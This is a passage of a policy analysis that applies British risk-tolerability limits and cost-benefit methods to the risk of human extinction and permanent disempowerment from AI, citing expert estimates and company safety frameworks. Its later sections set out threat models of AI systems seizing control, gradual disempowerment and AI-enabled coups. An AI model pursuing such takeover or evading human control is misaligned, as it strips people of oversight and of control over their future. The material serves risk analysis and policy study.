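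If every continuing risk between 0 and 20 per cent per century is equally likely, the average expected length of humanity's future is infinite, because the expected length grows without limit as the risk approaches zero. But this assumes humanity could last for ever. If something is certain to end humanity after a billion years, the average falls to about 75 centuries. Thorstad also questions whether people could bring about infinite value, because they could reach only a finite amount of space.

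### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached an infinite result in a different way, from ignorance about how bad a disaster could be. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls it the dismal theorem. It depends on three conditions:

1. *Fat-tailed uncertainty.* People don't know how widely outcomes can vary and have to estimate this from a limited number of observations. Since extreme disasters are rare, the data never rule them out, and their probability falls only slowly as they get worse.
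2. *Unbounded marginal utility.* As consumption falls towards zero, the value of a little more consumption rises without limit.
3. *No known limit to the damage.* Nothing that people know in advance guarantees that consumption will stay above some minimum.

If, as disasters get worse, the value of extra consumption rises faster than their probability falls, there is no upper limit on how much people today should give up to secure one more unit of future consumption. More data make the tail of the probability distribution thinner but don't create a limit.

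To get a finite answer for how much to spend, Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption below which people die, and linked it to the value of "statistical civilization", a counterpart of the VPF for everyone at once. With a risk aversion of 2, the minimum is about 1 per cent of today's consumption if that value is 100 times yearly consumption per person, and 0.1 per cent if it is 1,000 times. He complained that the answer then depends heavily on a number that nobody knows how to choose. Weitzman (2011) later said he was far more committed to the basic ideas about fat tails than to the theorem.

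For human extinction, the theorem would have to show that the value of survival is infinite. Humanity can't lose more in a catastrophe than the full value of its survival. If that value is finite, the expected loss is finite too, however fat the tail of the probability distribution.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, thought the conditions would rarely hold. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he shows that a fat tail is not enough, because the result also depends on how fast the losses grow. Suppose consumption is eight times less likely to fall to a quarter of today's level than to a half, and the probability drops eightfold again with each further halving. With a risk aversion of 2, each halving doubles the loss of utility, so it adds only a quarter as much to the expected loss as the last, and the total is finite. With a risk aversion of 4, each halving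 multiplies the loss by eight. This exactly offsets the falling probability, so each halving adds the same amount and the total grows without limit.

To estimate how fat the tail is, Nordhaus examined ten-year declines in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He concluded that infinite results would require a risk aversion of at least about 4, which is higher than economists normally observe and twice the value Weitzman used. But this is weak evidence about extinction, because no country in the data lost its whole population, and people in collapsing countries could get food and refuge from the rest of the world. Nordhaus also used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C, but no similar record exists for AI.

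Nordhaus's objection to unbounded utility applies better here. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid whose chance of hitting the Earth is 1 in 10^20, or even 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic and suggests treating such an outcome as extremely but not infinitely bad, just as health economists put a finite value on preventing a death.

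He also points out that the theorem doesn't include policies. Even if the expected loss from asteroids were infinite, the worst asteroids would have no bearing on what to do if nothing could stop them. The safety benefit depends on how much of the loss a measure prevents, so an infinite expected loss doesn't imply an infinite benefit. A safeguard that works on today's AI systems but fails on much more capable ones might leave the worst part of the tail unchanged.

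Nordhaus had already said in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He still took fat tails seriously, and his 2010 list of events that deserve careful attention includes asteroids, earthquakes, financial meltdowns and "robotic enslavement".

### Losses that money cannot replace

Someone could accept all these objections to giving survival an infinite price and still refuse to weigh extinction against money, because they deny that survival has a price at all. On this view, a cost can offset a loss only if the money could in principle make up for the loss. Extinction is irreversible and leaves nobody to compensate, so no sum could make up for it, and the cost of a safeguard is the wrong kind of reason for omitting the safeguard.

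However, every death is irreversible, and nobody can compensate the person who dies. British law has still weighed the cost of precautions against the risk of death since at least Edwards. The VPF reflects choices that people make beforehand about small risks, not compensation for a death, and they can make the same kind of choice about a small cut in the risk of extinction. So irreversibility alone can't rule out trade-offs, unless the law is also wrong to allow them for roof falls. Anyone making the argument has to explain why losing everyone is different in kind from losing one person. Parfit's comparison gives a reason to think extinction is far worse than the number of deaths suggests, but a far worse harm can still be open to trade-offs.

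Cost also matters to people who care only about preventing extinction. Suppose a government has £5 billion to spend. It could buy one safeguard that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, or ten that each lower it by the same amount for £500 million. If it ignored the price, it might reduce the risk by only a tenth as much. A developer's staff time is limited too, since engineers who work on one safeguard can't work on another at the same time.

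The law sometimes excludes cost, but it does so by setting a rule. ONR says firms cannot use cost-benefit analysis to override legal duties or to justify intolerable risks or poor engineering. MOD likewise tells its managers that they cannot use it to argue against a statutory duty. Parliament could require every practicable safeguard against extinction, whatever the cost, without anyone having to decide that survival has infinite value. Regulators can come close to this under existing law when they judge a risk intolerable.

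## Is the risk of extinction from AI already beyond the tolerable limit?

British regulators consider a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year intolerable for a member of the public. Many estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are higher, and one from a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company is more than a hundred times higher. If the limit applied to extinction, regulators would expect developers to reduce the risk at almost any cost, or to stop. But the estimates for AI are personal judgements, while regulators set the limit for power stations and factories, whose risks engineers can largely calculate from the failure rates of their parts.

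### Where the limits come from

The limits, like Locke's disproportion factors, go back to the Sizewell B inquiry. Sir Frank Layfield, who ran it, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power stations people should tolerate, so that Parliament and the public could debate them. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) and extended the approach to other industries in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001).

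People accept a risk if they are prepared to take it more or less as it is, but they tolerate a risk only if someone is controlling it properly and will reduce it further where possible.

HSE based its limits for individuals on risks that people already ran. In the riskiest large occupations, such as mining at the coalface, about 1 worker in 1,000 died each year, and only small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. HSE took 1 in 1,000 a year as the most that any substantial group of workers should bear for much of their working lives. For members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them, it set the limit ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000 a year, which happened to equal the average chance of dying in a traffic accident. The edge of the broadly acceptable region, 1 in 1,000,000 a year, is roughly the chance of being electrocuted at home.

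For accidents that kill many people at once, HSE started from a study of the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Safety improvements there had cut the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year, which ministers judged just tolerable. In 2001 HSE proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at any major industrial site should be considered intolerable if it is greater than 1 in 5,000 a year.

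HSE thought society might reasonably demand a lower risk where it has some choice about accepting the hazard. For new nuclear power stations, HSE adopted a benchmark risk of 1 in 100,000 a year for the person most at risk, partly because designers could achieve it. Advanced AI is also a hazard that society could choose not to create.

### Extending the limits to extinction

No regulator has applied these limits to human extinction, so the following figures are an extrapolation with no official standing.

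The individual limit stays the same for extinction, because it doesn't depend on how many people share the risk. It allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year.

The societal limit needs a rule for how the tolerable chance falls as the death toll rises. In HSE's withdrawn COMAH circular, inspectors were to assume a slope of −1 on a logarithmic graph of frequency against deaths, which means that an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be ten times less likely. Starting from 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000, this gives

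**highest tolerable chance per year = (1 ÷ 5,000) × (50 ÷ deaths) = 0.01 ÷ deaths**

| Deaths in one event | Individual limit, if everyone exposed dies | Societal limit, extended at a slope of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 69 million (everyone in the UK) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 6.9 billion |
| 8.2 billion (everyone alive) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 820 billion |

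For extinction, the societal limit is 82 million times stricter than the individual limit. The societal limit allows at most one expected death per century, however many people an accident would kill, while the individual limit allows 820,000 expected deaths a year when everyone is at risk. The two limits are equal only for an event that would kill 100 people.

Neither extension is satisfactory. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 1 per cent over a century, which is high for human extinction. A yearly chance of 1 in 820 billion means an average of one extinction in about sixty times the age of the universe, and no developer could produce evidence of safety that strong. A third, literal reading is that HSE's rule for accidents that kill "50 people or more" already covers extinction, but this would permit a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000, which is laxer than the individual limit.

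HSE warned against using the figures so mechanically. It described them as "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense" and said the societal limit applied directly only to major industrial installations. It doubted that the limit was valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. If the limit may not be valid for those accidents, we can hardly use it to decide what risk to accept for the whole species.

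The individual limit is still useful as an upper bound. If the chance of extinction is above 1 in 10,000 a year, every person on Earth faces a risk that HSE would call intolerable if it came from a local factory. It is hard to see why the risk should become tolerable because everyone else faces it too. The case for a much stricter limit is strong, but HSE's figures don't show how much stricter it should be.

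### Estimates of the risk from AI

A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year amounts to 0.1 per cent over a decade or 1 per cent over a century. So anyone who thinks AI has more than a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction in the next hundred years puts the risk beyond the individual limit.

One recent estimate puts the risk far above the tolerable limit. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent. Hubinger was defending Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives.

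The largest body of expert opinion is the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Jones cited. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers to one version of the survey's question, which asked for the chance that future AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median of 1,321 answers was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. The question set no time limit, so the yearly risk depends on the period an analyst assumes.

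The conversion is

**yearly chance = 1 − (1 − total chance)^(1 ÷ years)**

| Estimate | Period | Yearly chance | Multiple of the individual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: extinction, over 10% | 10 years, as stated | Over 1 in 95 | Over 105 |
| AI researchers' median: extinction or disempowerment, 5% | 10 years, assumed | 1 in 195 | 51 |
| The same median | 100 years, assumed | 1 in 1,950 | 5.1 |
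| Ord: existential catastrophe from AI, 10% | 100 years, as stated | 1 in 950 | 10.5 |

Every figure in the table exceeds the individual limit, and the smallest is about 400 million times the extended societal limit. The researchers' median of 5 per cent would fall below the individual limit only if the risk were spread over more than 500 years. But if a sceptic puts the chance of extinction at 0.5 per cent over the next century, the risk is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is below the individual limit.

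Not all the well-known estimates are about extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20 per cent chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. A disaster could fit either description and leave billions of people alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates such a catastrophe from extinction, because human populations are widely dispersed and some could survive the collapse of modern institutions.

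The difference matters less for the individual limit, which concerns each person's chance of being killed. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity in the next decade, the average person's risk is still about 1 in 950 a year, ten times the limit.

Spreading a risk estimate evenly over a decade or a century may also be misleading. Most of the danger probably comes from systems that nobody has built yet, so the risk may be very low this year and much higher in the year a company first deploys one. ONR does not generally let nuclear operators justify a high risk just because it will be short, and a developer who averaged a dangerous year with many safe ones would be making the same argument.

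The estimates cover all AI development, while the limits apply to one plant or site. If ten developers each contributed a tenth of the risk that Hubinger described, each would be responsible for a risk of about 1 in 950 a year, which is still above the limit. With more than a hundred equal contributors, each could be below the limit while the total stayed the same. HSE considered a similar problem with nuclear power and took the view that the combined risk from a whole family of reactors is what matters, because any one of them could cause the accident.

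It is unclear how much weight these opinions deserve. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for producing them and that they depend on theory and judgement about events that have never happened. They also vary with who answers. Before the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk*, the audience gave a mean of 50.5 per cent, three times the researchers' mean, probably in part because worried people are more likely to attend. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned. Learning about the subject may make people worry, but people who already worry may also be more likely to study it.

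HSE wanted the people who bear a risk to have a say in whether it is tolerable. In a May and June poll of 3,008 registered American voters, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). This doesn't show that voters tolerate the risk, because they were asked how likely extinction was, not how much risk they would accept. They might also feel powerless to change the risk, or have more pressing problems.

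### What an intolerable risk requires

HSE wrote in the COMAH circular that an operator must reduce an intolerable risk "almost irrespective of cost", so the disproportion factor jumps from about ten to practically infinite when the risk passes the tolerable limit. A safeguard that costs fifty times its benefit could be optional when each person's risk is 1 in 11,000 a year and compulsory when it is 1 in 9,000.

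If no safeguard brings the risk down far enough, the activity has to end. HSE would rule out an activity in the intolerable region whatever its benefits, unless the operator could modify it to make the risk tolerable. ONR expects the operator of an intolerably risky plant to shut it down "unless there is no safer alternative". An AI developer might appeal to this exception by claiming that if it stopped, less careful rivals would carry on.

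Cost counts again once the risk falls below the limit, so this is not quite the same as giving survival an infinite value. But that may not help developers much if the individual limit applies and everyone alive counts. Suppose safeguards have reduced the chance of extinction to a tolerable 1 in 10,000 a year, and another safeguard would halve it. At HSE's £2,264,000 per death averted, halving the risk is worth about £930 billion a year. With a factor of ten, the developer would have to spend up to £9.3 trillion a year, a tenth of world output.

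The extended societal limit, 1 in 820 billion a year, has the opposite problem. At that probability, extinction causes 0.01 expected deaths a year, worth about £23,000. If the probability were slightly above the limit, a developer would have to spend almost any sum to remove a risk that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis values at little more than £23,000 a year. The same is true of a chemical site where an accident would kill 50 people, because expected deaths are the same at every point on the limit line. HSE based the line on what ministers had tolerated at Canvey Island, not on the value of preventing a fatality.

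ONR treats the legal duty to reduce risk as separate from the three bands of tolerability, so an intolerable risk doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has broken the law. An operator that has taken every reasonably practicable precaution has met its duty even if the remaining risk is unacceptable. An operator whose risk is broadly acceptable can still break the law by leaving out a cheap and effective precaution.

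Regulators use the bands mainly to decide where to direct their attention and what to permit. That gives regulators real power over nuclear plants, which need a licence, but British law does not require a licence to train or release an AI model. ONR also thinks it has no authority to consider arguments such as "defence of the realm" and "keeping the lights on". If a regulator with similar powers judged an AI project intolerable, a developer who believed the country needed the project to keep up with its rivals would have to take that argument to ministers.

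### Who would set a limit for AI

Governments and companies have already promised to set limits. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) recounts that 27 nations and the European Union signed a statement at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and 16 AI developers signed safety commitments. The developers agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, but they could choose what to measure.

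In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguished two kinds of threshold. A *risk threshold* limits the probability and severity of harm, as HSE's limits do. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which a developer has to add safeguards. They thought risk thresholds were better in principle but too difficult to check. They advised deciding how much risk is acceptable, using that to help set the capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They considered regulators the most legitimate people to choose the acceptable risk, because the choice involves weighing harms against benefits and deciding how much the cost of safeguards should count.

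In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose defining the limit as a probability and severity per unit of time. One of their examples is a limit of 10 per cent a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They too want regulators to set the limit through a democratic process, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for American aircraft. Until regulators do so, they want developers to publish their own limits and justify any large departure from what other industries accept.

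Their method then links the limit to capabilities and safeguards, so that choosing any two determines the third. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the limit for extinction is 1 in 10,000 a year and the safeguards would fail to stop a catastrophe one time in 100. The developer could then build only systems that, without safeguards, would have at most a 1 in 100 chance of causing extinction each year. With the same safeguards, the extended societal limit would lower that maximum to 1 in 8.2 billion. Campos and colleagues note that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so a developer often has to stay within the limit by restricting what its systems can do.

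Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) use "intolerable" more broadly in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, to include severe discrimination, economic loss and unwelcome changes to social norms as well as mass death. They recommend wide safety margins, thresholds that governments, companies and the public work out together, and setting good thresholds soon rather than perfect ones later. But they deliberately give no definitive likelihoods, so we can't tell from their recommendations whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction is too high.

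### Limits in company policy and law

Companies have published many capability thresholds but no risk limit like HSE's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety policies of twelve developers and found that none stated what combination of probability and severity it would accept, or explained how it had decided what was acceptable.

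OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but gave no probability. xAI gave a figure of more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion of damage for misuse of its models, but gave none for loss of control. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to set acceptance criteria for the risk that its systems might pursue goals of their own, because it considered its thresholds for that risk exploratory.

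Stelling and colleagues scored the policies against Campos's framework, and the median score was 18 per cent. They work at SaferAI, which also produced the framework, so the low scores partly measure how far companies are from SaferAI's own proposals. The absence of a stated probability doesn't depend on the scoring.

Several companies judge their risk by comparison with others. Stelling and colleagues found that both OpenAI and Anthropic had clauses that let them consider competitors' practices. Anthropic's policy stated that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn that shifting baselines like this can let the total risk rise unnoticed. If each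 new model is a tenth riskier than the last, 25 new models will raise the risk more than tenfold. HSE's limits prevent this because they apply to the total risk from a site, however small the latest increase.

The EU has gone further than most governments in requiring developers to set limits, though it leaves the figures to them. Developers can show that they comply with its AI Act by signing a code of practice. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the code requires them to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and to add a safety margin for errors in testing, later improvements in capability and safeguards that people bypass. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave out this margin. The code also lets developers describe the risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical", so they can follow it without stating a probability of extinction.

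California's law SB-53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies. Stelling and colleagues explain that a company that violates its own policy faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A company with a vague policy therefore faces less risk of a fine than one with a strict policy. The maximum fine is also tiny compared with the £5 billion cost of the safeguard in the earlier example.

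### The problem of measurement

One objection to comparing AI with nuclear power or aviation is that nobody can measure the probability of extinction. American aviation rules require catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to once in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single plane. Engineers can't test a new aircraft for that long either, so they calculate the risk from the failure rates of its parts and later check the result against the experience of whole fleets. But Ziosi and colleagues note that there are no relevant historical data for loss of control over AI.

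Nuclear regulators have also had to manage without complete data. When HSE first estimated the chance of a large uncontrolled release from a modern reactor, it calculated about 1 in 1,000,000 a year. The calculation could not fully account for human error, so HSE put the true figure between that and 1 in 100,000. It called its figures "unavoidably broad estimates" but still used them. HSE thought it could keep the uncertainty to about a factor of ten because it understood how reactors fail. For AI, Hubinger's estimate differs by a factor of about 200 from that of a sceptic who puts the chance at 0.5 per cent over the next century, and the two may also disagree about whether the mechanism of failure exists.

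A numerical limit could also bias the estimates, which Koessler and colleagues list among the arguments against risk thresholds. If a company may proceed only when its estimate is low enough, it has an incentive to produce a low one, and the absence of data makes such an estimate hard to disprove. Koessler and colleagues would therefore let risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them.

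Hubinger's estimate would have to be more than 100 times too high for the risk to fall below the individual limit, so the risk would still exceed the limit even if the estimate were quite far off. But the estimate has no data behind it, so it could be wrong by a factor of 100 or more. The argument is stronger against a developer whose own senior staff believe the estimate, because it would be odd for that company to tell a regulator that the risk was tolerable.

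HSE may also judge a risk intolerable without calculating it precisely, if the hazard is so severe and so hard to control that nobody could be confident any reasonable safeguard would work. The government banned the chemical 2-naphthylamine on these grounds in 1967. It is a potent carcinogen that vaporises easily, so factories could not reliably keep workers from breathing it. The ban was easier to impose because industry had alternatives.

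On that criterion, another of Hubinger's statements may matter more than the 10 per cent. Axios reports that Hubinger said Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control. A regulator who accepted this could call the development of superintelligence intolerable without choosing between 1 in 95 and 1 in 20,000. The same reasoning would not apply to AI systems already in use unless the regulator also thought people could not control them.

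## How can permanent disempowerment be weighed when nobody dies?

Suppose the £5 billion safeguard lowers the chance of permanent disempowerment by one in a million and does nothing about extinction. If people would survive but lose control of their future, the safeguard averts no deaths, so its safety benefit is zero at any disproportion factor. A developer could refuse the safeguard even if it cost £1. If losing control also involved 1,000 deaths, the benefit would rise to £2,264.

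The limits of tolerability also leave out disempowerment without deaths, because they concern the chance of being killed. The AI researchers' median estimate of 5 per cent covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment. If half of that 5 per cent is disempowerment without deaths, comparing the estimate with the limits leaves out half of the risk.

### Ways to lose control

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, along with every realistic way of getting it back. People might still be numerous and prosperous. Delegating decisions to machines doesn't count as disempowerment if people can still challenge those decisions, change the objectives and revise the arrangements, even if they don't supervise every action.

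The most discussed scenario is a sudden takeover, in which AI systems outmanoeuvre people and institutions and seize control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower route that needs no plot by AI systems. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because none of these can run without people. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to pay for labour. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders.

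If AI systems do this work more cheaply, companies and governments that keep people in charge will lose out to those that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some states funded by oil revenue. Citizens could ask the government to share out the profits, but they would then rely for income on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

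Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of what the economy does. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to afford food or energy because AI systems outbid them for land and other resources, which could end in extinction. An analyst can count the deaths in the absolute case, but preventing the relative case still has a safety benefit of zero because nobody dies.

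*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that the loss of influence could begin before AI systems work independently. Teams of people and AI assistants might outcompete people working alone while producing work that fits human values less well.

A small group of people could also take control. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can withdraw their support. AI systems loyal to one person could replace them all, including the allies who helped with the coup, and keep pursuing that person's goals far into the future. Some people would still be in control, so it is debatable whether humanity as a whole would be disempowered, though the distinction would hardly matter for nearly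 all of the 8.2 billion people alive.

### Is it as bad as extinction?

Bostrom groups extinction with some futures in which humanity survives, and calls these futures "of comparable seriousness", because he thinks the worst part of extinction is the loss of the future's value. A civilisation that lasts a billion years but realises only a small part of that value, and can't feasibly be put right, loses nearly as much. Similarly, *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes existential catastrophe as getting locked into a bad set of futures, which could be extinction or an "unrecoverable dystopia".

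This reasoning supports treating permanent disempowerment and extinction equally only if a disempowered future would be nearly worthless. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, so by his definition a future run by AI systems with rich and happy lives might not be a catastrophe. Many people would disagree, but they would be objecting to the loss of human control itself, and would need to explain how much that loss matters.

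The case for ranking disempowerment below extinction is stronger if only people alive today count. Extinction would take away the rest of their lives, while relative disempowerment might leave their health, families and incomes intact. Most people already have almost no individual influence over the long-term future. They would still lose the ability to change things by acting together, but that is probably a smaller loss than death.

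Disempowerment could also be worse than extinction. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes a permanent totalitarian regime in which most future people live in very poor conditions. She notes that people who strongly prioritize preventing suffering may not consider extinction enormously bad, but are likely to consider such a regime a catastrophe. A single value for disempowerment would therefore cover outcomes ranging from comfortable lives without power to permanent misery. An analyst should value these outcomes separately and weight each by its probability.

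### Disempowerment as a fraction of an extinction

One way to put disempowerment into the formula is to compare it with extinction. Suppose disempowerment is certain unless people take a gamble. The gamble has a chance *q* of causing extinction, and otherwise leaves people in control of their future. If *q* is the highest chance they would accept, disempowerment counts as a fraction *q* of an extinction.

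The reasoning is the same as in the survey that compared road injuries with a risk of death. Give life under human control a utility of 1 and extinction a utility of 0. The gamble then has an expected utility of 1 − *q*, so disempowerment must also have a utility of 1 − *q*. The loss from disempowerment is *q*, compared with 1 for extinction. The safety benefit becomes

**risk reduction × q × people alive × VPF**

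For the one-in-a-million safeguard, this is *q* times the £18.6 billion that the same reduction in extinction risk would be worth.

| Highest chance of extinction people would accept (*q*) | Safety benefit | Most the developer must spend at a factor of 10 | Cost of the £5 billion safeguard ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.86 billion | £18.6 billion | 2.7 |
| 50% | £9.3 billion | £93 billion | 0.54 |

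At a *q* of 50 per cent, the developer must install the safeguard even at a factor of one. At 10 per cent, the developer must install it at a factor of three but not at a factor of one. At a factor of ten, the safeguard is required for any *q* above 2.7 per cent, so even someone who considers disempowerment far less bad than extinction could have to accept the requirement.

If people would rather die out than live under a particular regime, they would accept even certain extinction to escape it. The question then has to be reversed, to ask what chance of the regime would be as bad as certain extinction. Suppose they think a 50 per cent chance of the regime and a 50 per cent chance of continued human control would be as bad. The regime then counts as two extinctions, and the safeguard has a benefit of £37 billion.

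One of Greaves's definitions uses the same ratio. It counts an event as an existential catastrophe if the event destroys a large fraction of the expected value that extinction would destroy, and she suggests 90 or 50 per cent as reasonable thresholds. Disempowerment with a *q* of 10 per cent would not qualify. But people who think only of their own lives when they choose *q* leave out future generations, so someone who shares Bostrom's concern for the whole future could accept the survey's answer for those lives and still think it far too low overall.

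### Where a value could come from

Safety analysts already put money values on harms that don't kill. UKOPA's (2004) draft guidance for pipeline operators used £1.25 million for a death, £140,000 for a serious injury and £11,000 for a slight one. A serious injury counted as 11 per cent of a death, close to the lower *q* in the table. The resemblance is a coincidence, because people in injury surveys aren't asked what they would pay to keep control of the future. But the UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends evidence-based values for harms other than death and supports further studies, so officials could commission one on permanent disempowerment.

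The nearest evidence is about elections. *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2023) surveyed 2,000 people each in Brazil, France and the United States. Each person compared seven pairs of imaginary societies that differed in income, inequality, health insurance, social mobility and whether they had free elections. To make up for losing free elections, the average respondent would have needed extra income equal to 168 per cent of the national average in Brazil, 219 per cent in the United States and 236 per cent in France.

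An analyst can convert these figures into a rough *q* using the earlier logarithmic model of extinction, in which life at average consumption is worth ln(100), or 4.6. An American on an average income would need 3.19 times as much money to accept the loss of elections. The loss therefore amounts to ln(3.19), or 1.16, which is 25 per cent of 4.6. A *q* of 25 per cent would give the safeguard a benefit of £4.6 billion, slightly less than its cost.

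However, the same conversion gives an implausible result for health insurance. French respondents wanted 200 per cent more income to give up public health cover, which implies that they would accept a 24 per cent chance of extinction to keep it. Larger income figures such as this one are also extrapolations, because the personal incomes in the survey ranged only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average.

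The loss of elections is also a poor proxy for disempowerment. Permanent disempowerment would be worse than the outcome in the survey, because people under an ordinary dictatorship can hope that it will fall, and other countries remain free. But relative disempowerment might leave elections in place while making them less effective. At least three in four respondents gave democracy a positive weight, but a minority preferred societies without it.

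A survey could ask about disempowerment directly, using the method Chilton and colleagues used to compare causes of death. The researchers asked people to choose between two small increases in risk, then asked how large the chosen increase would have to become before they switched to the other. If someone is indifferent between an extra 10 in 50 million chance of disempowerment and an extra 1 in 50 million chance of extinction, their *q* is 10 per cent. This calculation works only if people weigh probabilities consistently. The researchers gave participants practice questions and discussed several strategies, including equalising the two risks, from which an analyst would learn little about how bad each outcome is.

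Respondents would also have to imagine a future that nobody has experienced. Surveying people who already lived in it could give worse answers. Ord's categories, as summarised on the EA Forum, include a "desired dystopia", a future that most or all of the people living in it want. If AI systems had shaped those people's values, a survey of them could produce a *q* of zero because they had lost control even over what they wanted.

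### Concerns and rights without a price

Regulators could instead treat disempowerment as a societal concern and weigh it without a money value. In his review for HSE, Spackman concluded that cost-benefit analysis can never capture every important consideration and that some may be impossible to value in money. This approach lets a regulator take loss of control seriously, but it doesn't help a court decide whether £5 billion is grossly disproportionate to a one-in-a-million improvement. HSE's measures of societal risk don't help either, because they count deaths.

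Another approach is to treat self-government as a right. A democracy doesn't let a company buy up its citizens' votes, even from people willing to sell them. Parliament could similarly forbid developers from building systems secretly loyal to their chief executive, without calculating how much that loyalty would harm everyone else. A right is harder to apply to a small chance of accidental disempowerment. Lawmakers would have to say how large a chance violates the right, or which precautions are enough to respect it.

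Existing health and safety law probably can't be used to weigh permanent disempowerment itself. The 1974 Act covers only risks to health or safety, and losing influence over the future is neither an injury nor an illness. Even Feakins and colleagues, who class total disempowerment with existential catastrophe, say that safety engineers consider physical, environmental and, increasingly, psychological hazards. A court could count hunger or mental illness caused by disempowerment, but it would need a new statute to count the loss of control itself.

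Even with a new statute and an agreed *q*, the formula would fit gradual disempowerment badly. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society could lose control while each AI system does what its owner asks. A safeguard that makes one developer's system more obedient might then barely reduce the risk. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process, and suggest measures such as limiting AI influence and strengthening human control over institutions. A single firm could not carry out most of these measures.

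### Judging permanence in advance

Nobody can observe that a loss of control is permanent, because recovery could still come later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that a failure to recover by some date doesn't prove permanence. Anyone who claims that a loss would be permanent has to explain why every realistic way to regain control would stay blocked.

Greaves gives an example of how even people living through a takeover might not know that it is permanent. A dictatorship takes over the world, and a resistance movement reasonably hopes to overthrow it. Only the regime's inner circle knows that its AI technology makes this impossible. The catastrophe happens at the takeover, though the rest of humanity may never find out. Defining a catastrophe by its *expected* loss lets an analyst include the chance of recovery instead of having to be certain that there is none.

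How much the chance of regaining control matters depends on whose future counts. Suppose people have a 2 per cent chance each year of regaining control. Someone with 40 years left to live would spend about 28 of them disempowered on average, so a *q* of 50 per cent for a lifelong loss falls to about 35 per cent. But if humanity could last a billion years, an average delay of 50 years is trivial. People would lose more than half of that time only if the yearly chance of recovery were below about 1 in 630 million.

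Permanent disempowerment still matters to people who care about the distant future, because recovery may be impossible. If there is a 30 per cent chance that recovery is impossible, and a disempowered future is worth nothing, the expected loss is at least 30 per cent of the future's value, however quickly people would recover otherwise.

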